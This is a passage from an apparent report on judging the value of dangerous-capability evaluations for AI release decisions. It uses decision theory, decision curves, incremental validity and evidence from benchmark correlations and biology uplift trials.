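The first factor is the number of safe models for each harmful one. If the base rate is 1% and the loss ratio is 100, the developer should withhold a model whose score is even slightly more typical of harmful models than of safe ones. If the base rate is 5% instead, the developer should withhold a model even when its score is up to five times as typical of safe models as of harmful ones.

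In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist screening for breast cancer detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women with a strict mark, or detects 95% and wrongly flags 50% with a more lenient one. Suppose that an AI evaluation had the same two settings and the loss ratio was 100. Acting on the evaluation would then beat both always releasing and always withholding at base rates between about 0.25% and 3.8% with the strict mark, and between about 0.52% and 9.1% with the lenient one. A developer that could choose either mark would therefore benefit from the evaluation at base rates from about 0.25% to 9.1%.

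At a base rate of 5%, for example, the strict mark has no value. The lenient mark lowers the loss from 0.95 to about 0.73. Half of the safe models fail it, but the developer would otherwise have withheld all of them.

### Showing the value for different costs

People who disagree about the loss ratio may still agree on whether an evaluation is useful. Doctors have a similar problem, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues developed in 2006, shows the value of a test across a range of such preferences. It has become very common in medical research, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a PubMed search found more than 3,400 results for 2022 alone.

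The method starts from a threshold probability, the chance of disease at which a patient would be indifferent between treatment and no treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means that leaving a disease untreated is considered 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. For AI models, withholding takes the place of treatment, and the threshold is 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss ratio. A loss ratio of 100 gives a threshold of about 0.99%.

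The net benefit of a policy is then

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. A true positive is a harmful model that the developer withholds, and a false positive is a safe model that it withholds. The fraction t/(1 − t) equals 1/L, so the formula counts each safe model withheld as 1/L of a harmful model caught. Releasing everything always has a net benefit of zero.

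The next table applies the formula to the running example at a base rate of 1%. The figures are per 10,000 candidate models, 100 of them harmful, so a perfect test would score 100 in every row.

| Loss ratio | Threshold probability | Follow the evaluation | Withhold everything | Release everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | −19 | −890 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 47 | −230 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 70 | 1 | 0 |
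| 300 | 0.33% | 77 | 67 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 79 | 90 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these net benefits against the threshold probability. The evaluation is worth using wherever its curve is above the curves for always releasing and always withholding, which in this example means loss ratios from about 12 to 446. Two people who put the ratio at 20 and 400 should therefore both want the evaluation, even though their estimates are far apart.

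The gap between the curves also gives the value calculated earlier. At a loss ratio of 100, following the evaluation is better than withholding every model by the equivalent of catching 69 harmful models per 10,000 candidates. Multiplying 69 by the loss ratio gives 6,900 units of loss avoided, or 0.69 per candidate.

Medical studies usually examine loss ratios much closer to 1. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%, which correspond to loss ratios from 19 down to 1. A curve for dangerous capabilities would need to extend to far lower thresholds, where small errors in sensitivity matter a lot because each missed model adds such a large loss.

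The method also needs a defined action. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends it only where a predicted risk leads to a specified step, such as a treatment or a further test, and warns against using it as a general measure of how useful a system is. A developer could draw a decision curve for the rule "withhold this model if it fails", but not for an evaluation whose results only inform a discussion.

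### Restricted release as a third option

Adding restricted release to the choices requires two more numbers, the share of the harm that remains after the restriction (e) and the share of the benefit lost (k). The expected loss of restricting every model is then p × e × L + (1 − p) × k.

Suppose, as a further invented example, that a restriction leaves 10% of the harm and gives up 30% of the benefit. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer should now release a model without restrictions if its probability of being harmful is below about 0.33%, withhold it if the probability is above about 6.5%, and restrict it in between. The value of the evaluation changes a lot:

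| Base rate | Value if the only options are release and withhold | Value if the developer can also restrict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.37 |

At a base rate of 5%, a pass justifies a restricted release but not an unrestricted one, so the developer now withholds the models that fail and restricts those that pass. At 0.1%, a flag justifies restricting a model but not withholding it. The useful range grows from 0.12%–4.3% to about 0.04%–24%, which now includes the 10% base rate in the original table of 100 models.

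At 1%, however, the evaluation loses most of its value. A developer without it can restrict every model, for a loss of about 0.40, much less than from releasing them all or withholding them all. The evaluation lowers that loss only to 0.30.

### An estimate for cyber attacks

In practice, somebody has to estimate how much harm remains under each kind of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. It then adds up the extra harm due to AI across all types and multiplies the total by an "exposure scalar" for each release option, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers.

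They apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, this model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. They take 0.60 as the success rate for attacks of this kind. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more attempts with it, and $4 million of harm from each success. The extra harm is therefore 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Adding nine other types of attack gives $67.9 billion for public access:

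| Release option | Estimated extra harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They use $1 billion as a reference point, a figure taken from California's law on frontier AI. They note that the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

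Most of the inputs are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to this total. The exposure scalars are their own guesses and aren't based on measurements. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help.

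Some of the conclusions hold even if these inputs change a lot. If the total cost of cybercrime were $100 billion, the estimate for public access would still be $13.6 billion. If AI helped defenders cancel out all the extra harm from less skilled attackers, who account for about 73% of the total, about $18 billion would remain. But all the estimates would fall if AI caused far fewer extra attacks than assumed.

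The result for vetted customers is much less robust. It depends on scalars that range from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most capable. If vetting were a little over three times less effective than these values imply, the estimate would pass $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues call their figure a target for auditors to check, and they don't claim that any existing vetting scheme achieves it.

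The capability result has little effect on the harm estimates. Even if a model never completed the simulated attack, the estimate for public access would be $49.9 billion, because most of the assumed harm comes from phishing, fraud and other simple crimes that the simulation doesn't measure. The estimate would be about $29 billion with safety filters and about $0.16 billion for vetted customers. Each release option therefore stays on the same side of the $1 billion line whether the model succeeds 6 times in 10 or not at all, so the evaluation would have no value to a developer that based its decision only on that line. This comparison keeps the assumed help with simple crimes fixed, though a weaker model would presumably give less of it.

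Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard separate from the dollar figures, which they don't intend as a release rule. Under this standard, a developer adds safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at least some of the time with a fixed computing budget. They justify the standard by the change from no completions to some, since no model had completed the whole attack before 2026. They give no overall figure for biological weapons because they think the evidence is too thin.

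Their method also estimates only the harm under each option, not the benefits that people lose when a developer restricts a model. It can show that the harm from an option exceeds a limit, but choosing the option with the lowest expected loss would also require an estimate of those benefits.

### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

Many people would object that no loss ratio, whether 100 or any other number, makes sense for the worst harms. A pandemic would kill people who never agreed to the risk, while a delay mostly reduces a company's revenue and inconveniences its customers. Even in medicine, where the stakes are smaller and the records are much better, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* describes the gains from correct decisions and the losses from wrong ones as usually unknown and impossible to measure.

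The usual reply is that a developer makes this comparison whether or not it states it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that each threshold probability corresponds to exactly one ratio of losses. If a developer releases a model that it thinks has a 2% chance of being harmful and withholds one that it puts at 5%, it is acting as though the loss ratio were between 19 and 49. An infinite ratio would mean withholding every model with any chance of being harmful, and no developer does that. Swets and colleagues add that a decision-maker who can't estimate each loss separately can estimate just their ratio instead.

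This reply seems right, but it shows only that a choice implies a ratio, not that the ratio is a good one or that the developer is entitled to choose it for everyone else. Vrieze illustrates how much can depend on the ratio with a patient who has a 1% risk of suicide. The calculation favours sending the patient home if a death is 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary stay in hospital, but admission if it is 1,000 times as bad. Vrieze then asks who the stakeholders are, how to measure and weigh what each would lose, and whether the difficulty of doing so is a reason to ignore these questions.

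Some safety engineers avoid trading one loss against another by setting fixed goals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A developer could set a maximum acceptable risk and choose the most beneficial option below it. This is easier to explain and audit than a loss ratio, but the developer would give up any amount of benefit to get just below the limit and none to reduce the risk further.

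The reply also assumes that the developer has a probability in mind. Safety frameworks usually set thresholds for capabilities or test scores, which don't imply a loss ratio. In the running example, a developer that withholds models that fail and releases those that pass is acting as though the loss ratio multiplied by the base-rate odds were between 0.125 and 4.5. If it believes that 1 model in 1,000 is harmful, its loss ratio could be anywhere from about 125 to 4,500. If it believes that 1 in 10 is harmful, the ratio can be no higher than about 40. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the pass mark how seriously a developer takes the harm unless they also know how common it thinks harmful models are.

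## What does a new evaluation add to the ones already run?

When someone proposes a new evaluation, the developer usually has results from several older ones. Psychologists call the predictive accuracy that a new test adds to existing information "incremental validity".

An accurate test can have no incremental validity. If a developer gives a model the same exam twice and gets the same answers, the second score is as accurate as the first but adds no information.

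### Two scores and their overlap

For two tests that each produce a score, the standard formula is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the validity coefficients of the old test and the new one, r₁₂ is the correlation between their scores, and R is the validity of the best weighted combination of the two tests.

Suppose the old test has a validity of .50 and the new one .40. If their scores correlate at .80, R² is (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.32)/0.36, or 0.25, so the validity of the two tests combined, R, is .50, the same as that of the old test alone. If the scores correlate at .30, R² is (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.12)/0.91, or about 0.32, and R rises to about .56.

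Rearranging the formula shows where the difference comes from. The new test raises R² by

(r₂ − r₁r₁₂)²/(1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁r₁₂ is the validity the new test would have if it predicted danger only through what it shares with the old test. In the first case the product is .50 × .80 = .40, which equals the new test's actual validity. In the second case the product is only .15.

The gain in the second case is modest. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 invented models are harmful, and the developer withholds 50. According to the nearest row of Taylor and Russell's table, for a validity of .55, the developer catches about 14 harmful models instead of 12 and withholds two fewer safe ones. With a loss ratio of 100, that avoids about 202 times the loss from withholding one safe model. The new test is therefore worthwhile if running it on all 1,000 candidates costs less per model than about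 a fifth of the loss from withholding one safe model.

The new test would become useful again if its correlation with the old one were above .80. At .90, R is about .51, because the best combination subtracts part of the new score from the old one. This could make sense if both scores mostly reflected general skill and the subtraction removed some of it. But a developer would need results from many models whose danger is already known before it could trust such a weighting.

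### Counting the same evidence twice

The same problem arises with tests that only flag or pass a model. McFall and Treat (1999), two clinical psychologists, defined the aim of assessment as reducing uncertainty about the probabilities of events, a Bayesian view that they considered consistent with incremental validity. For a developer that already has some results, the likelihood ratio of a new one has to be conditional on them:

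P(new result | harmful, earlier results)/P(new result | safe, earlier results)

In the running example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose the developer adds a second invented evaluation, also with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The two evaluations are conditionally independent if, among harmful models and among safe ones separately, the first result does not help predict the second. In that case, the developer can multiply the two ratios, so two flags together have a likelihood ratio of 64.

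The next table compares this with a pair of tests that tend to make the same mistakes. It shows the results for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe models. The overlap is about halfway between none and the most these accuracies allow, which *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* treats as moderate.

| Results | Harmful models, independent tests | Harmful models, overlapping tests | Safe models, independent tests | Safe models, overlapping tests |
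| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 640 | 720 | 10 | 60 |
| Only one flags | 320 | 160 | 180 | 80 |
| Both pass | 40 | 120 | 810 | 860 |

With overlapping tests, two flags have a likelihood ratio of 720/60, or 12. Among models the first test flagged, the second flags 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the safe ones, so its flag has a conditional ratio of only 1.5. A developer that multiplied the tests' individual ratios, 8 by 8, would count most of the first flag's evidence twice. At a base rate of 1%, it would put the chance that a model with two flags is harmful at 39% instead of the correct 11%.

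Double counting is more dangerous when the model passes. With a base rate of 10% and a loss ratio of 100, a developer that assumed the tests were independent would put the chance that a model that passes both tests is harmful at about 0.55%, which is low enough to release it. Because the tests overlap, the true chance is about 1.5%, and the developer should withhold the model.

The overlap reduces the second test's value because that test is less sensitive to the harmful models the first one missed, which are the ones the developer most needs it to catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among cases the first caught and less sensitive among those it missed. In the table, the second test flags 80% of harmful models overall, but only 80 of the 200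 (40%) that the first test passed.

Running the same evaluation many times doesn't correct a fault that every run shares. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives an example resembling a rare disease, in which one positive result is negligible evidence but many repetitions eventually give an accurate diagnosis. This works only while the repetitions remain conditionally independent. Repeated runs can average out luck in a model's answers, but not the effect of evaluators giving the model poor tools in every run.

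### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Double counting depends on whether two tests' errors correlate, meaning whether the tests tend to miss the same harmful models and flag the same safe ones. The results of two good tests should correlate anyway, because both respond to real differences in danger, so a correlation between results is not enough to show double counting.

The two independent tests in the table have unrelated errors, but their results can still correlate across a mixed group of models. With the same two tests, the correlation is .49 if half of the models are harmful, .31 if 10% are, and .05 if 1% are.

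Two tests' scores can also correlate because both track danger. If nothing else connects them, the correlation should equal the product of their validities, r₁ × r₂. Tests with validities of .50 and .40 should correlate at .20, and excellent tests with validities of .90 and .80 should correlate at .72. Adding the second excellent test would still raise the combined validity from .90 to about .93. A correlation of .72 between two mediocre tests would be much more worrying, because it would suggest that their errors overlap. Evaluators therefore can't judge this overlap from scores alone. They also need results from models they already know to be harmful or safe.

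### How far AI benchmarks overlap

Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly, and much of their shared variation tracks the model's size or age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. The method was factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.474). After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48.

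Later studies found a similar pattern in other collections of models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed twelve benchmarks across 96 versions of frontier models, and the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Developers mostly don't publish these models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date predicted the factor about as well as size did in Kearns's data, with an R² of 0.505. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out no change.

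In a test closer to a developer's problem, Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three separate factors explained 81%. The extra four percentage points came from linear prediction methods. With tree-based methods, which predicted less well overall, the simple average did better than the three factors.

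If a new dangerous-capability test were equally predictable, its scores would correlate at about .88 with the average of the older ones. Suppose that this average predicts harm with a validity of .50. A new test with a validity of .44 would then add nothing, and one with a validity of .50 would raise the combined validity only to about .52. To make much difference, the new test would have to predict harm clearly better than all the old ones together; otherwise, its score would mostly reflect how new the model is.

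This is an extrapolation, because neither Kearns nor Zhu included dangerous-capability tests. The size of the common factor also depends on the analysis. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for their levelling off near the top and bottom, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, whether or not the analysis included model size. A similar transformation of Zhu's data raised the share to 91.8%. The link to model size is more robust, since all three large factors in Kearns's transformed data still rose with model size.

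The overlap may also be smaller among models of the same generation, which differ less in general skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the main component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This is weak evidence, because the first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four. If the decline is real, a specialised test of virology or hacking could add more now than in 2023.

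In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models very differently, whereas knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked them so similarly that the two kinds could hardly be told apart.

A weak correlation with older tests doesn't prove that a new safety test is informative. The part of its score that older tests can't predict could be noise or could reflect something other than the intended risk. For example, Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

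Researchers found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to correlate, and that format predicted correlation better than subject did. The effect was strongest when another language model graded the answers. This suggests that a developer whose existing tests are all graded by a language model may learn more from a new test with a different format than from another model-graded test on a new topic.

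Zhu proposes that anyone introducing a benchmark check whether it forms a separate factor after adjusting for release date, and whether several factors from the existing benchmarks predict it better than a single average does. A benchmark that fails both checks is measuring general progress again. But neither check uses an outside outcome, so neither can show whether the new score predicts harm. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark for something the existing set doesn't cover needs an external criterion.

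### Flagging on any result or on all of them

A developer with several results needs a rule for combining them. The two simplest are to flag a model if any test flags it, and to flag it only if all of them do. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas for independent tests. Under the "any" rule, a harmful model escapes only if both tests miss it, and a safe one passes only if both tests pass it. The "all" rule reverses this. For two tests with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90:

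| Rule | Sensitivity if independent | Specificity if independent | Sensitivity if overlapping | Specificity if overlapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if any test flags | 1 − 0.20² = 0.96 | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Flag only if all flag | 0.80² = 0.64 | 1 − 0.10² = 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold however the tests depend on each other. The false-positive rate under the "any" rule is at most the sum of the two tests' separate rates, and the sensitivity under the "all" rule is at least the sum of their sensitivities minus 1. Here, the "any" rule wrongly flags at most 20% of safe models, and the "all" rule catches at least 60% of harmful ones.

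The "any" and "all" rules differ only when the tests disagree. If the tests are independent, one flag and one pass have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so a split result is only slight evidence of harm. With a loss ratio of 100 and a base rate above about 0.56%, the developer should withhold a model with a split result, which means using the "any" rule. Below that base rate, it should use the "all" rule.

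This table shows how much the tests lower the expected loss per candidate if the developer uses the better rule, or ignores the results when neither rule helps:

| Base rate | One test | Two independent tests | Two overlapping tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

At a base rate of 1%, the first test provides most of the benefit, and a second, equally accurate test adds only 0.07. At 5%, one pass isn't enough to justify a release but two are, so the first test has no value on its own. A new evaluation can therefore be worth much less or much more than its accuracy suggests, depending on which results the developer already has.

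At 10%, two overlapping tests have no value to a developer that knows about the overlap. A developer that assumed the tests were independent would do worse than with no tests, because it would release every model that passed both. Its expected loss would be about 1.33 per candidate, compared with 0.90 if it withheld every model.

Adding tests under a fixed rule can also make decisions worse. At a base rate of 0.1%, adding a second independent test under the "any" rule raises the loss from 0.12 to 0.19. With ten such tests, the rule would flag about 65% of safe models. A developer that runs dozens of evaluations and withholds a model if any score is alarming would need a much stricter threshold for each evaluation.

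A new test adds the most when it catches what the existing test misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) notes that the "any" rule, which counts a positive result on either test as positive, is most sensitive when the two tests' results are negatively correlated among people who have the disease. For a biological risk, a second set of exam questions would probably miss many of the same models as the first. An uplift trial might do better, because it can detect a model that knows no more than other models but explains laboratory work more clearly.

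### When a cheaper test is enough

A developer can save money by running the tests one after the other. Under the "all" rule, it needs to run the second test only on models the first one flagged, and under the "any" rule only on those the first one passed. Böttcher and colleagues show that this is as accurate as giving every case both tests. In the table of 100 invented models, the "all" rule would require 17 second tests and the "any" rule 83.

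Pokharel and colleagues considered a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected with COVID-19. They assumed that a cheap rapid test detected 70% of infections and correctly cleared 97% of uninfected people. Confirming each positive result with a slower laboratory test reduced false positives from 2,400 to 48 and required only 16,400 laboratory tests, but it raised missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400. A developer that fears releasing a harmful model should be wary of using a second evaluation only to confirm positive results, because a harmful model missed by the first evaluation would never be given the second.

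The simple test can avoid most of these misses if it is easier than the real task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* recommends starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. The proposal concerns the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. An evaluation must be suitable (informative enough about the risk) and necessary (no equally effective evaluation is less burdensome), and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes computing time, staff time and interference with the developer's business, and the same test may burden a small company more.

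The proposal compares three evaluations of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if it saw signs of higher risk. If a model failed HonestCyberEval, that would be reassuring, but a model that succeeds may still be incapable of a real attack.

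All three count as necessary in this comparison, because each reaches some level of effectiveness that the others can't match at a lower burden. The comparison treats them as alternatives, but a regulator that already has BountyBench results needs to know what CyberGym would add, which depends on how often the two produce the same errors.

Complete overlap can be an advantage in a cheap screening test. Suppose every model that fails the easy version of an evaluation would also fail the full version. Running the full evaluation only on models that succeed at the easy version then gives the same verdicts as running it on all of them. The easy version has no incremental validity, but it saves money if it costs less than the full evaluations it makes unnecessary. If it rules out 60% of candidates, it saves money as long as it costs less than 60% as much as the full evaluation.

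The saving depends on models failing the easy version because they lack the capability. A model with poor tools, like GPT-4 Turbo before it got better ones, could fail the easy version and never reach the full evaluation. The saving also shrinks as models improve. If 95% of candidates succeed at the easy version, running it first saves money only if it costs less than a twentieth as much as the full evaluation. A developer that already expects its model to succeed should go straight to the full evaluation.

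## How can the accuracy of a dangerous-capability evaluation be measured?

The running example's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 are invented. To measure the real figures directly, a developer would have to release many models, including those the evaluation flagged, and count how many caused serious harm. No responsible developer would do this, and the count would be hard to interpret anyway, because serious harm is rare and may follow a release by months or years. Records of past releases are of limited help, partly because they cover only the models developers chose to release.

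Evaluators check dangerous-capability evaluations against substitutes for harm, such as expert ratings of written plans or laboratory work with a harmless virus. The more closely the substitute tracks the harm, the more they learn about the evaluation's accuracy.

### Kinds of validity

A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, and the further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which people can observe directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. In the paper's example, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which can be checked directly. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well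 as a human expert, because reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

Evaluators borrow several kinds of validity from psychology. Content validity means that the test covers the relevant cases. A biology evaluation with only exam questions leaves out practical tasks such as buying equipment and keeping cells alive. Construct validity means that the test measures the intended ability and nothing else. A hacking test lacks construct validity if models can succeed by remembering a published solution. Criterion validity means that the scores agree with a trusted outside measure, which may be another test taken at the same time or a later outcome. The validity coefficient in the earlier sections measures criterion validity, with harm as the outcome.

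A developer can check content validity by asking virologists to read the questions, and can look for evidence of construct validity in how different tests correlate. A release decision depends most on criterion validity, which is the hardest kind to establish for dangerous capabilities because it requires data on outcomes. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already lists benchmarks among its indicators of systemic risk. If those benchmarks don't capture the risk, they could create a false sense of security.

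Unreliable scoring limits criterion validity however good the questions are. Reliability here means the correlation between two independent scorings of the same models. In standard test theory,

observed validity = true validity × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

A test's validity can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If two experts' ratings of the same answers correlate at .40, a test scored by one expert has a validity of at most .63. Averaging the ratings of four such experts raises the reliability to about .73 and the limit on validity to about .85.

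An unreliable outcome measure makes a test look less accurate than it is. Suppose a test with a reliability of .64 would correlate at .80 with uplift if both were free of scoring error. If the trial measures uplift with a reliability of .49, the observed correlation will be about .45.

### From a benchmark score to harm

Validity also shrinks when evaluators check a test against a substitute for harm, and the substitute against harm itself. Suppose a benchmark's scores correlate at .70 with uplift, the help a model gives people, and uplift correlates at .50 with real harm. If the benchmark predicts harm only through uplift, its correlation with harm is .70 × .50 = .35.

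In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 hypothetical models are harmful, and the developer withholds the 50 with the most dangerous scores. A developer that mistook .70 for the benchmark's validity against harm would expect to catch about 20 harmful models. If the actual validity were .35, it would catch about 8. Withholding 50 models at random would catch 2.5 on average.

The figure of .35 assumes that the benchmark is related to harm "only through uplift", meaning that among models giving equal uplift, the benchmark score does not help predict harm. The correlation would be higher if high scores also reflected an ability to do damage without any human help, and lower if high scores led developers to add stronger safeguards. Without the assumption, correlations of .70 and .50 are compatible with any correlation between the benchmark and harm from about −.27 to .97.

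Estimating even the benchmark's link to uplift takes a lot of data. If researchers had uplift results for ten models and found a correlation of .70 with a benchmark, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .13 to .92. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a regression to past trials so that developers can predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. It also suggests that before researchers rely on a safe task as a stand-in for a dangerous one, they show that it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above, for example, 0.25. An R² of 0.25 is a correlation of .50, so two links that only just met this standard could give a validity of .25 (.50 × .50).

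The evidence linking uplift to harm is mostly opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey that asked forecasters to suppose a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their answer is a useful estimate of how much of the uplift would translate into harm, but no outcome data support it.

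### How an uplift trial works

Unlike a benchmark, an uplift trial includes people who use the model. In the basic design, researchers recruit people without expertise and randomly give some of them access to a model. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, and the results are judged by people who don't know which participants had access. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except access to the model, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

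Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to show whether participants added anything or only passed on the model's answers. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. The ratio doesn't reflect the starting success rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5.

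They also want larger trials than is usual in behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, which they suggest setting at a ratio of 5. If the trial finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. A trial can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result doesn't by itself show that the model is safe.

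Even a large trial has to use a safe task, and its participants lack an attacker's motives, money and time. Its results also depend on how participants use the model. If novices ask poor questions, the trial may show little uplift from a model that would greatly help someone more persistent.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The 153-participant trial mentioned in the first section is the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind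 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used an AI model.

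Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have made success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, though leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74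 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gave better evidence about large effects. The upper limit of 2.62 is well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a threshold, so a fivefold uplift is unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models.

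### What benchmarks had suggested

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Surveyed experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the trial's participants would complete the laboratory tasks without models and 27% with them. Both predictions were too high, and the trial didn't find the advantage they expected from model use.

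A study of computer-based tasks found an effect much closer to the benchmark results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

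The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 with science and programming experience each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Participants on the written tasks also chose their problems from a shared list. Still, the effect is large, and most of the models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

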